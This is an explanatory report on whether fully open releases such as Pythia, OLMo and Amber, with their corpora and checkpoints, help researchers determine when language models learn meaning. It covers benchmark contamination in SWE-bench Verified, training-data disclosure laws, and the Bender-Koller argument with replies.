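# Does open training data help reveal when language models learn meaning?

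## What is meant by meaning, open training data and training dynamics

A language model is a computer program that estimates what is likely to come next in a text. Developers train it by running it over a very large body of text, called its training corpus, and correcting its predictions. Nothing in this procedure links words to what they stand for. Linguists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such a program can learn meaning or only the patterns in which words occur. A few organisations publish their models along with the whole training corpus and copies of the model saved throughout training. Researchers use these releases to study when a model begins to handle meaning and which text it learned this from.

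### Next-word prediction, internal states and checkpoints

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position in the corpus it takes the preceding tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then checks which token really came next and computes the surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. A probability of one half costs about 0.69 (with natural logarithms), and a probability of one in a hundred costs about 4.6. Over a longer stretch of text the costs add up:

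$$\text{surprisal}(x_1 \dots x_n) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1 \dots x_{i-1})$$

The training program makes small changes to the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower the average surprisal. Each change is called a step. The research group EleutherAI built Pythia, a suite of models, to study training (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023). Each step in Pythia's training used 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens, and a full run of 143,000 steps used about 300 billion.

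The model turns incoming tokens into outgoing probabilities by computing a list of numbers for each token and revising that list layer by layer. These lists are its internal states. The 70-million-weight Pythia model has six layers and 512 numbers per token; the 12-billion-weight one has 36 layers and 5,120 numbers per token. Nobody assigns the numbers a role in advance, so to find out what they encode, researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the text from the internal states while keeping the model's own weights fixed.

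A checkpoint is a copy of the weights at a known point in training. A researcher can load one from 5% of the way through and test it exactly like a finished model. Repeating the test over a series of checkpoints shows the training dynamics, meaning how the model's behaviour and internal states change during training. A skill's emergence point is the first checkpoint that reaches a chosen score on a chosen test. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, found emergence points for 91 small tasks. In one, the model must turn "run" into "running"; in another, it is told that rain wets the ground and that it is raining, and must say whether the ground is wet. They took about 20 checkpoints per model from the first trillion tokens, so for the longer runs an emergence point can be off by tens of billions of tokens. That is probably precise enough for their purpose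 of comparing the order in which different models learn skills.

### Form and meaning

Form is the observable side of language. It consists of strings of words or symbols and the patterns in which they occur. "Ann sold Bob the car" and "Bob bought the car from Ann" differ in form but describe the same sale. "Bob sold Ann the car" uses the same words as the first sentence but describes a different sale, so a program that matched sentences by shared words alone would wrongly pair it with the first.

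It is harder to say what the first two sentences share, and philosophers disagree about it. In practice, researchers choose something they can test, and their choices vary.

Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, test equivalence, which is whether two expressions have the same denotation. An expression's denotation is the value it stands for, such as a truth value, a number or an object. In the small logical language they use, "(T ∧ F)" (true and false) and "(F ∨ F)" (false or false) are equivalent because both denote false. The training text consists of assertions, which are strings such as "a=b" that indicate that two expressions have the same value. A model emulates the meaning of the language if it turns this text into representations from which one can decide whether two expressions mean the same thing, without using further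 assertions.

Entailment is a looser relation than equivalence because it can hold in only one direction. "Ann sold Bob the car" entails "Ann sold something", but not the other way round. Tests of world states check whether a model keeps track of the situation a text describes, such as who owns the car after the sale. Some researchers test the sense of a construction, a grammatical pattern that carries meaning of its own. In "the more he read, the less he knew", the pattern conveys that the two quantities change together, though no single word means that.

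"Semantics" can also refer to a weaker measure. In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) take a word's vector (its list of numbers inside the model) at each checkpoint and compute how closely its direction matches that of the word's vector in the final model. They count the word's semantics as mature when the similarity levels off. This shows when a representation settles, but does not test whether it has anything to do with what the word stands for.

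A model might recognise equivalent formulas and still lose track of who owns the car, so the point in training when it starts to succeed on one of these measures doesn't establish when it learns "meaning" in general.

### Two senses of "transparency"

When people call a language model transparent, they usually mean that its developer has disclosed how it was made. The relevant part here is open training data, the publication of the full text the model learned from.

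Wu and colleagues use the word for something else. Their paper, a 2022 preprint that appeared in a journal in 2023, has a title much like the question of this report, but it concerns a property of languages and not the disclosure of data. Write ⟦e | κ⟧ for the denotation of an expression e in a context κ, where the context is the text to its left and right. Write λ² for the empty context, and ∅ for the case where the expression is not valid. Wu and colleagues call a language strongly transparent if, for every expression and every context,

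$$⟦e \mid κ⟧ = ⟦e \mid λ^2⟧ \neq \varnothing \quad \text{or} \quad ⟦e \mid κ⟧ = \varnothing.$$

A language is strongly transparent if every expression in it has the same denotation wherever it occurs as it has standing alone. The logical language in "Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning" meets this condition. For example, "(¬F)", or "not false", is true both by itself and inside "(T ∧ (¬F))". English does not meet it, because verbs such as "believes" can affect what the words after them contribute to the truth of a sentence. The paper reports that models did well on the strongly transparent language and worse once the denotations of its expressions depended on context. Whether a language is strongly transparent doesn't depend on whether its training data is open.

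### What the open releases contain

Most models called open are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the finished weights but not the text they were trained on. *Puro-2B* (2026) notes that an outside group cannot reconstruct the original training run without the exact corpus, the order of the samples and the complete training state.

Islam and Zaman (2026) measured the gap in *What Carries Forward?* by scoring 41 releases on 24 criteria for disclosing pretraining (the long first phase of training, on general text). The 27 open-weight releases scored between 1 and 10, and the 14 fully open ones between 14 and 18. Some of that difference is built in, because the availability of data and code affected both how releases were grouped and how they scored. Pythia, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Amber, the main model families discussed below, each scored 17.

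None of the fully open releases documented the share of each language in its corpus to the audit's standard, and only three documented the share of each subject domain. None of the 41 fully reported the overlap between training text and test items, which matters because a model may pass a test of meaning by having seen the answers. Islam and Zaman audited only the documentation, however. If a corpus is public, a researcher can count the shares of languages and domains or search for the test items.

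Liu and colleagues needed models with fairly dense checkpoints, so they chose Pythia, two generations of OLMo and two models from LLM360. OLMo comes from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which now writes the name "Olmo". *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) documents the second generation, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the third. LLM360, an initiative for fully open models, began with Amber, a general English model, and CrystalCoder, a code model, both presented in *LLM360* (2023). The table adds a newer release, Instella-MoE, from the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026).

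| Release | Sizes, in weights | Training text | Checkpoints | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | eight, from 70 million to 12 billion | public, about 300 billion tokens, with a tool that rebuilds every batch | 154 per model | Biderman and colleagues |
| Amber, CrystalCoder | 7 billion each | public, with its sequence | intermediate checkpoints, with the optimizer states needed to resume training | *LLM360* |
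| OLMo 2 | 7, 13 and 32 billion (also 1 billion) | public | thousands | *2 OLMo 2 Furious* |
| OLMo 3 | 7 and 32 billion | public, up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then 150 to 200 billion in two later stages | intermediate checkpoints from every stage | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Instella-MoE | 16 billion, of which 2.8 billion are active for any one token | public data mixtures | from every major stage | *Instella-MoE Technical Report* |

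All these releases include training code. They differ most in how well a researcher can match a checkpoint to the text the model had been trained on by that point.

Pythia is the most controlled of them. Its 154 checkpoints are the untrained model, ten early ones at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps. Every size was trained on the same text in the same order, so a difference between two sizes at the same step cannot come from the data. EleutherAI also trained a second copy of each model on a version of the corpus without near-duplicates. The full corpus, the Pile, is a collection of mostly English text. It has 334 billion tokens, slightly more than the standard models were trained on, so Biderman and colleagues urge anyone counting words in the training data to use their data loader instead of the raw collection.

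*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) leaves out the 2.8-billion-parameter model because of a possible mismatch between its public checkpoints and the published data order. EleutherAI's *PolyPythias* add runs from other random seeds, with information on the training data for each. These runs help show whether an emergence point is due to chance in a single run.

Pythia is also old, and its models were trained on about a twentieth as much text as OLMo 3. Researchers still use it to study the start of training. *Learning to Read Out* (October 2026) uses 32 Pythia checkpoints, 20 of them from the first 7% of the run (before step 10,000).

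OLMo 3 is closer to current practice. Ai2 publishes both the text the models were trained on and the larger pool of 9 trillion tokens from which it drew the main mix. The first generation already came with tools for inspecting which data a model was trained on at each step, as *OLMo* (2024) describes. But OLMo 3 lacks very early checkpoints. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues list the checkpoints for the 7-billion-weight model, and the first one after the untrained model is step 1,000. The list ends at step 1,413,814, and Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo 3 7B* puts the first stage at 5.93 trillion tokens, so step 1,000 falls at about 4.2 billion tokens. In Pythia, the same researchers found that models begin to prefer correct word endings and similar forms before 100 million tokens. Pythia has seven checkpoints in that range, counting the untrained model. OLMo 3's first trained checkpoint comes some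 40 times later, and they could not date the same onset there.

The OLMo 2 checkpoints only partly fill the gap. Neelectric, in *Stage clarifications*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists a checkpoint of the 7-billion-weight model at step 150, labelled 1 billion tokens. Ai2's *OLMo-2-0425-1B-early-training* is a later re-run of the first 37,000 steps of the smallest model, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens. That is still too coarse to track learning in the first 100 million tokens, and the re-run is not identical to the original because training on this hardware is not fully repeatable. These limits matter little for skills that appear after tens of billions of tokens, but dates for the earliest learning come from Pythia or from small models that researchers train themselves.

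Newer releases are still open but add little for studying early training. Ai2 (2026) released Olmo Hybrid in March, a fully open 7-billion-weight family with a different internal design. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), released in October, comes with openly available training datasets, code and the "major" intermediate checkpoints. Like Instella-MoE's checkpoints, these show what a stage of training added, but little about when in the stage the change happened. Ai2's news list for August to November 2026 includes new training code but no newer Olmo text model.

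With a working definition of meaning and a test for it, researchers need only a model's checkpoints to determine when it learns meaning. If a developer published the checkpoints but withheld the corpus, researchers would still find the same emergence points.

The other question is whether the training data reveal anything about how a model learns meaning that tests of the model alone would miss. A researcher who has the corpus and knows its training order can look up which text a model was trained on before an emergence point, or change some of the text and train again. Training data attribution means estimating how much particular training examples contributed to a model's behaviour. An influence function, for example, estimates how the behaviour would change if a single example had slightly more weight in training.

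## Whether the training data are needed, or tests of the model suffice

Suppose a model is told that Ann sold Bob the car and correctly answers that Bob now owns it. It may have worked this out from the sale, or the same passage and answer may have been in its training data. A researcher who has the corpus can search for the passage. If it isn't there, the model cannot have recalled it word for word. Without the corpus, the researcher has to find another way to tell whether the model recalled the answer.

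The main reason for wanting the corpus is to check whether a model is recalling text from it, but the corpus also lets researchers count how many examples of a construction the model was trained on. A model that handles "the more he read, the less he knew" after fifty sentences of that kind has learned it very differently from one that needed five million, though both could get the same score on a test. The order of the training data also shows what the model was trained on just before its behaviour changed.

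### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Recall has already spoiled SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test made up of 500 programming tasks. Each task comes from a bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the repair, and has to write a repair that passes hidden tests. This is partly a test of meaning, since the model must turn an English description into code that behaves as described.

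OpenAI curated SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, for reasons it gave in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It first noticed signs of recall in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of these tasks, on the web framework Django, had hidden tests that required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the parameter anyway, and that it was introduced around Django 4.1.

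OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task: GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the description, the original repair and the hidden tests, and could change its approach over 15 turns. Another model judged how much task-specific detail the answers contained. The strongest cases were checked again to make sure that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, reproduced details of the description word for word and the repair with its exact line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the original code. All three models could reproduce the repair or exact details of the description for at least some tasks.

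Both sides can use this audit. OpenAI exposed the recall by questioning three models, two of them from competitors whose training text it presumably cannot search. But questioning finds only what a model can recite. A model trained on a repair may fail to reproduce it on request and still write a better answer because of it. OpenAI does not report how many of the 500 tasks each model had seen, and questioning could at best have produced a minimum. Searching the training text would identify the tasks that appear in it word for word. OpenAI has GPT-5.2's training text but does not report searching it.

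OpenAI also found many faulty tasks, a separate problem that makes recall more damaging. Software engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Most often, the tests required details that the description left open. A model that understands the description may well fail such a task, while one that remembers the repair passes. OpenAI found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, and attributes this to the extra information they had.

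### What tests can settle without the corpus

The `edit_only` task also shows how a test can expose recall without access to the training data. If a prompt contains too little information to determine the answer, a model that answers correctly has either guessed or got the answer from somewhere other than the prompt.

A researcher can also write test items that recall doesn't help a model answer. The simplest are new, unpublished items, such as the tasks that OpenAI has experts write privately for its GDPval benchmark. Inventing a word is a stronger safeguard against recall. The researcher might explain in the prompt that to "trelf" something to someone is to lend it in exchange for borrowing something of theirs, then say that Ann trelfed Bob her car for his boat and ask who owns the boat. No earlier text can contain the answer, because nobody had used the word that way.

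When a test uses a counterfactual rule, recall leads a model to the wrong answer. Suppose a model is told that in Ann's town a buyer becomes the owner only a week after paying, and is asked who owns a car the day after Bob pays for it. The usual answer, Bob, is now wrong, so the model passes by applying the rule rather than following the familiar pattern.

A researcher who has the weights can also change the model's internal states. The model reads "Ann sold Bob the car" in one run and "Ann sold Carol the car" in another, and the researcher copies some of the internal numbers from the second run into the first. If the model now answers that Carol owns the car, those numbers affect its answer about ownership. The researcher would still have to check that they encode the owner and not just the last name mentioned. Such a result is stronger evidence than a probe's success, which may be partly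 due to the probe's own training. It is evidence about what the model does now, regardless of the text it was trained on.

Researchers can also apply this approach to checkpoints to study when a model learns. For each of 91 small tasks, Liu and colleagues condensed the internal states behind a model's correct answers into a single list of numbers. They then predicted the learning curve of a held-out task from the other tasks' learning curves and the similarity between the lists. The predictions accounted for 68 to 84% of the variation in the held-out curves, depending on the model. They needed no training text, but had to measure the other tasks at every checkpoint.

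These methods rule out that a model is recalling particular strings, but not that it is following a familiar pattern. The "trelf" question is structured like a textbook exercise, with a definition followed by a case, and a model may have read many such exercises. With the training corpus, a researcher can find out how common the pattern was and how close the nearest example came to the test item. Searching the corpus can't settle whether applying a learned pattern to new words amounts to understanding, because that depends on what one means by meaning.

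Good new items are also hard to write, and a benchmark that is fairly free of recall can still be a poor measure of what it is meant to test. When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, on which its questioning had found fewer and milder cases of recall and no model could reproduce a complete repair. OpenAI later retracted the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after its automated pipeline flagged 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken and its human reviewers flagged 249. The faults were overly strict tests, vague or misleading prompts, and tests that let incomplete repairs through. By the time of the retraction, the pass rate of leading models had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

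### What takes retraining

A search can show that a text was in the training corpus, but not that the model learned anything from it. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) present *OLMoTrace*, a tool that matches a model's output to its training text, and warn against treating the matches as causes of that output.

The same goes for counts and order. Common words occur in more varied contexts than rare ones, so if models learn common words earlier, the cause may be the number of occurrences or the variety of contexts. Suppose a Pythia model begins to answer ownership questions at step 20,000. The previous checkpoint is 1,000 steps earlier, and the model trained on about 2.1 billion tokens in between. Something in those tokens may have made the difference, or the skill may equally have been building up over the 40 billion tokens before them. Comparing Pythia's eight sizes won't help, because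 they all trained on the same text in the same order. The researcher has to remove or change some text, train again and see whether the skill still appears at the same point.

Researchers who cannot retrain a model can learn little from its corpus about what caused the model's behavior, but they can still use the corpus in other ways. They can rule out word-for-word recall of a passage by showing that the corpus doesn't contain it. They can also count examples to put an upper limit on how many the model needed. If a corpus contains forty sentences with some construction and the model handles new ones correctly, then forty direct examples were enough, given the rest of its training data.

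Retraining a large model can also cost millions of dollars, so researchers mostly retrain small models or repeat only part of a run. They then have to argue that the result holds for the large model they wanted to explain.

### What developers disclose

Two laws now require developers to publish information about their training data. The EU's AI Act requires a public summary for every general-purpose model on the EU market, including open-source ones. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. The developer names the large public datasets it used and lists the top 10% of the internet domains it scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken from each (small companies can list fewer). It gives the size of the training data as one of three very broad ranges. The summary covers all stages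 of training, but the developer does not have to give the exact mix of sources or identify individual works.

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers to disclose 12 kinds of information about their training data, according to Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect*. These include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points (a range will do), the dates of collection, and any use of synthetic data (data generated by a model). The law calls for a "high-level summary" but doesn't define how detailed it must be or expressly require a searchable list of works (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). It also counts testing and validation as "training", according to Mondaq's *AI Legal Updates*, so a summary may list datasets the model never learned from. The developer xAI is challenging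 the law. A judge refused to block enforcement against the company, and in November 2026 xAI asked a federal appeals court to reverse that decision. The court had published no ruling by 28 November.

A summary of the training data lets a researcher rule out a few things. If the developer stopped collecting text before anyone wrote a test, the test cannot be in the corpus. However, the test's contents may be older than the test itself. SWE-bench came out in 2023, but its tasks come from code fixes that programmers had already published.

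For most questions about meaning, though, a summary is too coarse. A researcher who knows that a developer used Wikipedia and a thousand news sites may still not know whether the text included a particular test passage, how many sentences of the form "the more …, the less …" it contained, or what text the model had been trained on by a given checkpoint. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that the practices, standards and reasons behind a dataset also stay hidden. For research on learning, filtering matters as much as sources, because the model learns nothing from a page the developer discarded.

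Many developers were slow to publish even this much. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) looked for EU summaries in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. In March, the same authors' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) still reported none from the leading developers. The duty to publish summaries had applied to new models since August 2025, but enforcement was not due to start until August 2026. Of the five documents they graded, the one for the Swiss model family Apertus did best, with an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. A similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, which was not labelled as an AI Act summary, got a D and an F. These grades measure how well a developer filled in the template, not how much it disclosed.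 Bria AI, for example, got an A for usefulness with a model trained only on licensed data, for which the template requires very little information.

Voluntary disclosures do not fill the gap either. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score fell to about 41, from 58 the year before, though stricter indicators may explain part of the fall. Training data was among the areas companies disclosed least about. No company adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and its tests, not even IBM, which scored 95 overall. Islam and Zaman found similar results for the 41 downloadable models they audited. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives DeepSeek only 32 points and Alibaba 26, though both publish their weights.

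The table sets these duties and practices against what a researcher could do at each level of disclosure.

| What is public | What a researcher can establish | What stays unknown | Present duties and practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | whether the finished model passes a test, which internal states affect an answer, and any recall that questioning brings out | when the model learned something, and whether it had read an item it cannot recite | DeepSeek and Alibaba (Stanford CRFM) |
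| Summary of sources | the main datasets and websites, and roughly when the developer collected them | whether a given text was present, how often, and when the model read it | the EU template (European Commission) and California's AB 2013 (Mondaq) |
| Full corpus | whether a string is present or absent, how often it occurs, and its overlap with tests | what the model had read before a change in behaviour | neither law requires it; the Index asks whether any third party has direct access (Wan and colleagues) |
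| Corpus with order and checkpoints | emergence points, and the text that came before each | whether that text caused the change | neither law requires it, and the Index has no separate indicator for it; Pythia offers the closest match between text and checkpoints |
| Everything needed to retrain | what happens when some of the text is missing or different | effects at sizes too expensive to retrain | Pythia, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3; the Index has separate indicators for access to code and for whether outsiders could replicate the data |

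Closed models such as GPT-5.2 fall below the top row. Outsiders can send them prompts but cannot read or change their internal states. The argument that tests make the corpus unnecessary is weaker for these models, because one of the best testing methods requires the weights. In the bottom rows, a release with everything needed to retrain is little more useful to a researcher who can't pay for a training run than a corpus released with its training order and model checkpoints.

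### From open models to closed ones

Nobody outside the companies can study the leading closed models in this way, so researchers have to ask whether results from open models apply to them. Even comparing their size with that of the largest OLMo 3 model, which has 32 billion weights, is hard, because Google, OpenAI and xAI score no points on Stanford CRFM's results page for basic information about their models, including size.

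Liu and colleagues compared the order in which skills emerged in ten open models, using a rank correlation that is 1 if two models acquire the skills in the same order and close to 0 if the orders are unrelated. It averaged 0.81 over all 45 pairs of models and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Even Amber and the code model CrystalCoder reached 0.87. This is some direct evidence that results transfer between open models, and an encouraging sign that they don't depend much on one particular corpus.

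Differences in size seem to matter more. The 13-billion-weight OLMo 2 model's agreement with four Pythia models rose from 0.64 to 0.66, 0.76 and 0.83 as their size increased from 410 million to 12 billion weights. It agreed less with the 1-billion-weight model of its own family (0.72) than with CrystalCoder (0.89). The models with 7 to 13 billion weights all agreed with each other at 0.82 or more. Perhaps the order becomes more stable as models grow, in which case it might hold for much larger ones too. Or these models may agree because they are close in size, in which case the figures are weak evidence about frontier models.

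The agreement between models on the order of skills also depends on counting a skill as emerged at a fixed accuracy, here 80%. It dropped substantially when Liu and colleagues instead used a fraction of each model's own best score. They also ranked all the skills a model never acquired as tied for last, which may overstate the agreement between models that fail at the same hard tasks. Even when models acquired skills in the same order, they reached them after different amounts of training.

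Synthetic data raises a different problem because the corpus doesn't include the text used to train the model that generated the data. A researcher might find ten thousand synthetic exercises about buying and selling and conclude that the model being studied learned about ownership from them. But the exercises may make sense only because the model that wrote them had learned about ownership from something else. The EU template asks developers to name any publicly marketed model that generated their training data, but the name helps only if that model's corpus is open.

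Later training stages are harder still to compare. In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own answers, and the training program strengthens the tendencies behind those that score well. A corpus assembled before the run cannot include these answers. Wan and colleagues note that reinforcement learning is moving developers' attention away from pretraining on internet text. The emergence points come from pretraining, so they do not show what these later stages add or change.

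How far a finding carries over therefore depends on the kind of finding. If an open model trained only on text passes a sound test of entailment, then text can teach that much, however large other models become, though a closed model may have learned it another way. The rough order in which models acquire simple skills probably carries over, but the number of examples they need probably doesn't, because it may well change with model size and the rest of the training data. Failures carry over least. If a 7-billion-weight model cannot keep track of who owns the car, that is weak evidence that a much larger one can't.

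## The case that text alone cannot teach meaning, and the replies

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), argue that training a model only to predict text cannot teach it meaning, however much text is used. If they are right, searching checkpoints for the moment when such a model learns meaning is pointless, and tests that appear to detect it must be measuring something else. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the language-processing researchers polled in 2022 thought that a model could gain more than a trivial understanding of language from text alone.

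### Meaning as a link to something outside language

People speak or write in order to achieve something, such as informing someone or asking for help. Bender and Koller call this purpose the communicative intent, and they define meaning as a relation between expressions and intents:

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

E is the set of expressions and I is the set of intents. Each member of M pairs an expression with an intent that a speaker can use it to convey, and understanding an expression means working out the intent from it. Listeners rely on a second relation, C, which links each expression to its conventional meaning, the part that stays constant across all its uses. If Ann writes "I sold Bob the car", the conventional meaning is that a sale took place. Her intent may be to explain why she can't give a friend a lift, and the friend has to work that out from the sentence and the situation.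 Bender and Koller require only that conventional meaning can be interpreted, for example by checking whether it is true in a model of the world. They don't choose between theories of what it is.

Their argument can be put in four steps:

1. Meaning relates expressions to something that is not language.
2. To learn such a relation, a learner needs some signal about the side that is not language.
3. A language model's training data contain only form, which gives no such signal.
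4. So a language model cannot learn meaning from its training.

More text doesn't help, because the problem is the kind of data the model gets. The argument also applies only to models trained solely to predict strings. Bender and Koller say it does not apply to a system trained further on data such as reading-comprehension questions, because those mark how pieces of text relate in meaning.

Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and type messages to each other over an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics, and in time it can predict B's replies accurately. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Bender and Koller think the octopus might manage small talk. But when A sends instructions for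 a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus can only reply with praise that B often used. When a bear chases A and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus has no idea what she means.

Nobody disputes that the octopus would fail to pick out a coconut from a row of objects. The claim that its messages would eventually give it away is more interesting, because it is a prediction about text that anyone can test on a language model. Bender and Koller sent the bear message to GPT-2, a model from 2019, which produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Three years after their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) pointed out that then-current models often gave plausible answers to questions like how to build a coconut catapult.

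This counts against the prediction, but less than it seems to. Chat models have usually had training beyond text prediction, so the argument doesn't strictly cover them, and they have read far more building instructions than the octopus did. A fairer test would ask an open model, before any chat training, about a newly invented device, and then search the training corpus for anything similar. Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail because people keep forming new intents, so it would have to memorise infinitely many replies. That assumes it answers by looking replies up, but in their story it also generalises between words that occur in similar contexts.

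They also appeal to how children learn. Dutch-speaking children who watched German television did not pick up German, and toddlers learn a word better when they and the speaker are attending to the same object. This is stronger evidence about interaction than about text, because the children watching television had pictures as well as speech and still didn't learn German. How children learn also doesn't settle what a very different learner could do with vastly more text.

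### The Java learner and the unit tests

Bender and Koller's second example is easier to test. They imagine a language model trained on all the well-formed code in the programming language Java on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model never sees a compiler or sample inputs and outputs for any program. They take a Java program's meaning to be the function from its inputs to its outputs, so the test is whether the model can work out what a new program prints. Their point is that this test, which they call ridiculous, seems unfair because the training data contain nothing about how to execute a program.

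Real code on GitHub does contain some information about what the code does, though. Programmers write unit tests, which are short pieces of code that check whether a program gives the right output for a given input, such as `assert add(2, 3) == 5;`. Bender and Koller concede that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from these tests. But they add that its developer would first have to equip it to recognise and interpret them, so it would have partial grounding (some link to what the code does) in addition to form.

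There is no obvious reason why the developer would have to do anything. A model that reads the line above from left to right will assign a higher probability to the "5" if it works out the sum internally. Training on next-token prediction favours that, even if nobody tells the model that the line is a test. So this concession goes further than Bender and Koller allow, since it implies that whether training data are "only form" depends on the corpus. Unit tests are one kind of assertion, and *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021) formally analyses what a learner can get from assertions.

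Open training data let researchers test this argument on code. A researcher who has the corpus can search it for unit tests, worked examples and comments that give a program's output, then train one model with this material and another with it removed. If only the first model can predict the output of new programs, Bender and Koller were right about code without assertions, but most real code models fall outside their argument. If both can, the argument fails even for the case they designed it for. Without the corpus, nobody can tell which of these cases applies to a given model.

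### Meaning as conceptual role

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the idea that meaning has to be a link to objects. People understand "justice" and "perpetual motion machine", though neither term has an object to point to. Nor is the meaning of "postage stamp" tied to the paper stamps people have seen, since a stamp could be made of glass, or sprout wings and fly the letter to its destination. It would still be a stamp, roughly, because someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered. On this view, a concept's meaning lies mainly in its relations to other concepts, such as payment, letter and delivery. Philosophers call these relations its conceptual role. Reference is an optional part of that role that matters for some words but not others.

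These examples count against the view that meaning is reference, but Bender and Koller don't quite hold that view. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, and they say explicitly that an intent can be about an abstract or purely hypothetical world. Their definition therefore covers "If there were a king of San Francisco, he'd live in the Presidio." They insist that meaning connects language to something outside it, and a speaker's intent is outside language even if the king doesn't exist.

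Piantadosi and Hill have a stronger reply to the claim that a learner needs a signal about what is outside the text. They argue that people's concepts shaped the text and left traces in it, much as gravity leaves traces in the moon's movements that let an observer work out a theory of it. They cite a mathematical result that the full geometry of a high-dimensional system can sometimes be reconstructed from a single measurement tracked over time. They also cite AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, which often leaves a space for a zinc ion in exactly the right place even though it was never shown one. Bender and Koller themselves describe language as a projection of communicative intents into form, but they call it hopeless to recover the intents from the projection. Piantadosi and Hill's analogies don't prove that this recovery is possible for language, but they do show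 that a learner can sometimes infer something that is missing from its data.

There is some evidence that models recover such structure. In an experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, which Coelho Mollo and Millière describe, GPT-3 saw a few colour words paired with numerical colour codes and then gave good codes for other colour words. It seems to have already learned how the colours relate to each other, and to have needed the examples only to match the colours to the codes. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) cites evidence that models of text, images, sound and neural signals arrive at a similar geometry, and concludes that regularities in text alone can encode "implicit grounding".

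That conclusion doesn't follow if grounding means a link to particular things. Suppose a model has exactly the right pattern of similarities between "red", "orange" and "green". The same pattern would fit any other set of things arranged in the same way, so it doesn't establish that "red" stands for red. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more generally that some mapping between two structures is trivially easy to find, so a matching structure can't be enough for reference. They make a possible exception for words like "and" and "or", whose meaning may consist entirely of their relations to other expressions.

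If meaning is conceptual role, a model acquires it by degrees. A model that assigns a high probability to people sticking stamps on letters has part of the concept of a stamp, and gains more as it connects stamps with payment and delivery. Piantadosi and Hill compare this with the discovery that water is H₂O, which enriched a concept that already had meaning. Scores across checkpoints would then form a curve for each concept, and the point of emergence would depend on the score the researcher chose as a cutoff. Piantadosi and Hill also say that training data alone cannot establish which meanings a model has, because the data may not show how the model's internal states relate to each other. The corpus could still help explain where a particular relation came from, for example by showing how often stamps and letters occurred together before the model connected them.

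### Reference through a word's history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, ask the narrower question of whether the words in a model's output refer to anything. In their example, ants crawling through sand happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends the same sentence in a text message. The ants' pattern isn't about anyone, but Luke's message is about the mathematician Peano, and it is false because Gödel proved the theorem.

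Now suppose Luke has only just come across the name, in an article consisting of that one false sentence. What he believes about "Peano" fits Gödel and not Peano, but his message is still about Peano, because he picked up the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. This view, called externalism, comes from the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. It also explains how someone who can't tell a beech from an elm can use "beech" to refer to beeches.

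A model's training text has the same kind of history. Form alone may not determine what a word refers to, but the text comes from people who used its words to refer, and the model needs no access to that history. Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have proved that models' words refer, since that depends on whether a model counts as part of a speech community, and perhaps on whether it has some minimal, implicit intention to use words as the community does. They find the obvious reasons for saying no unconvincing, but leave both questions open.

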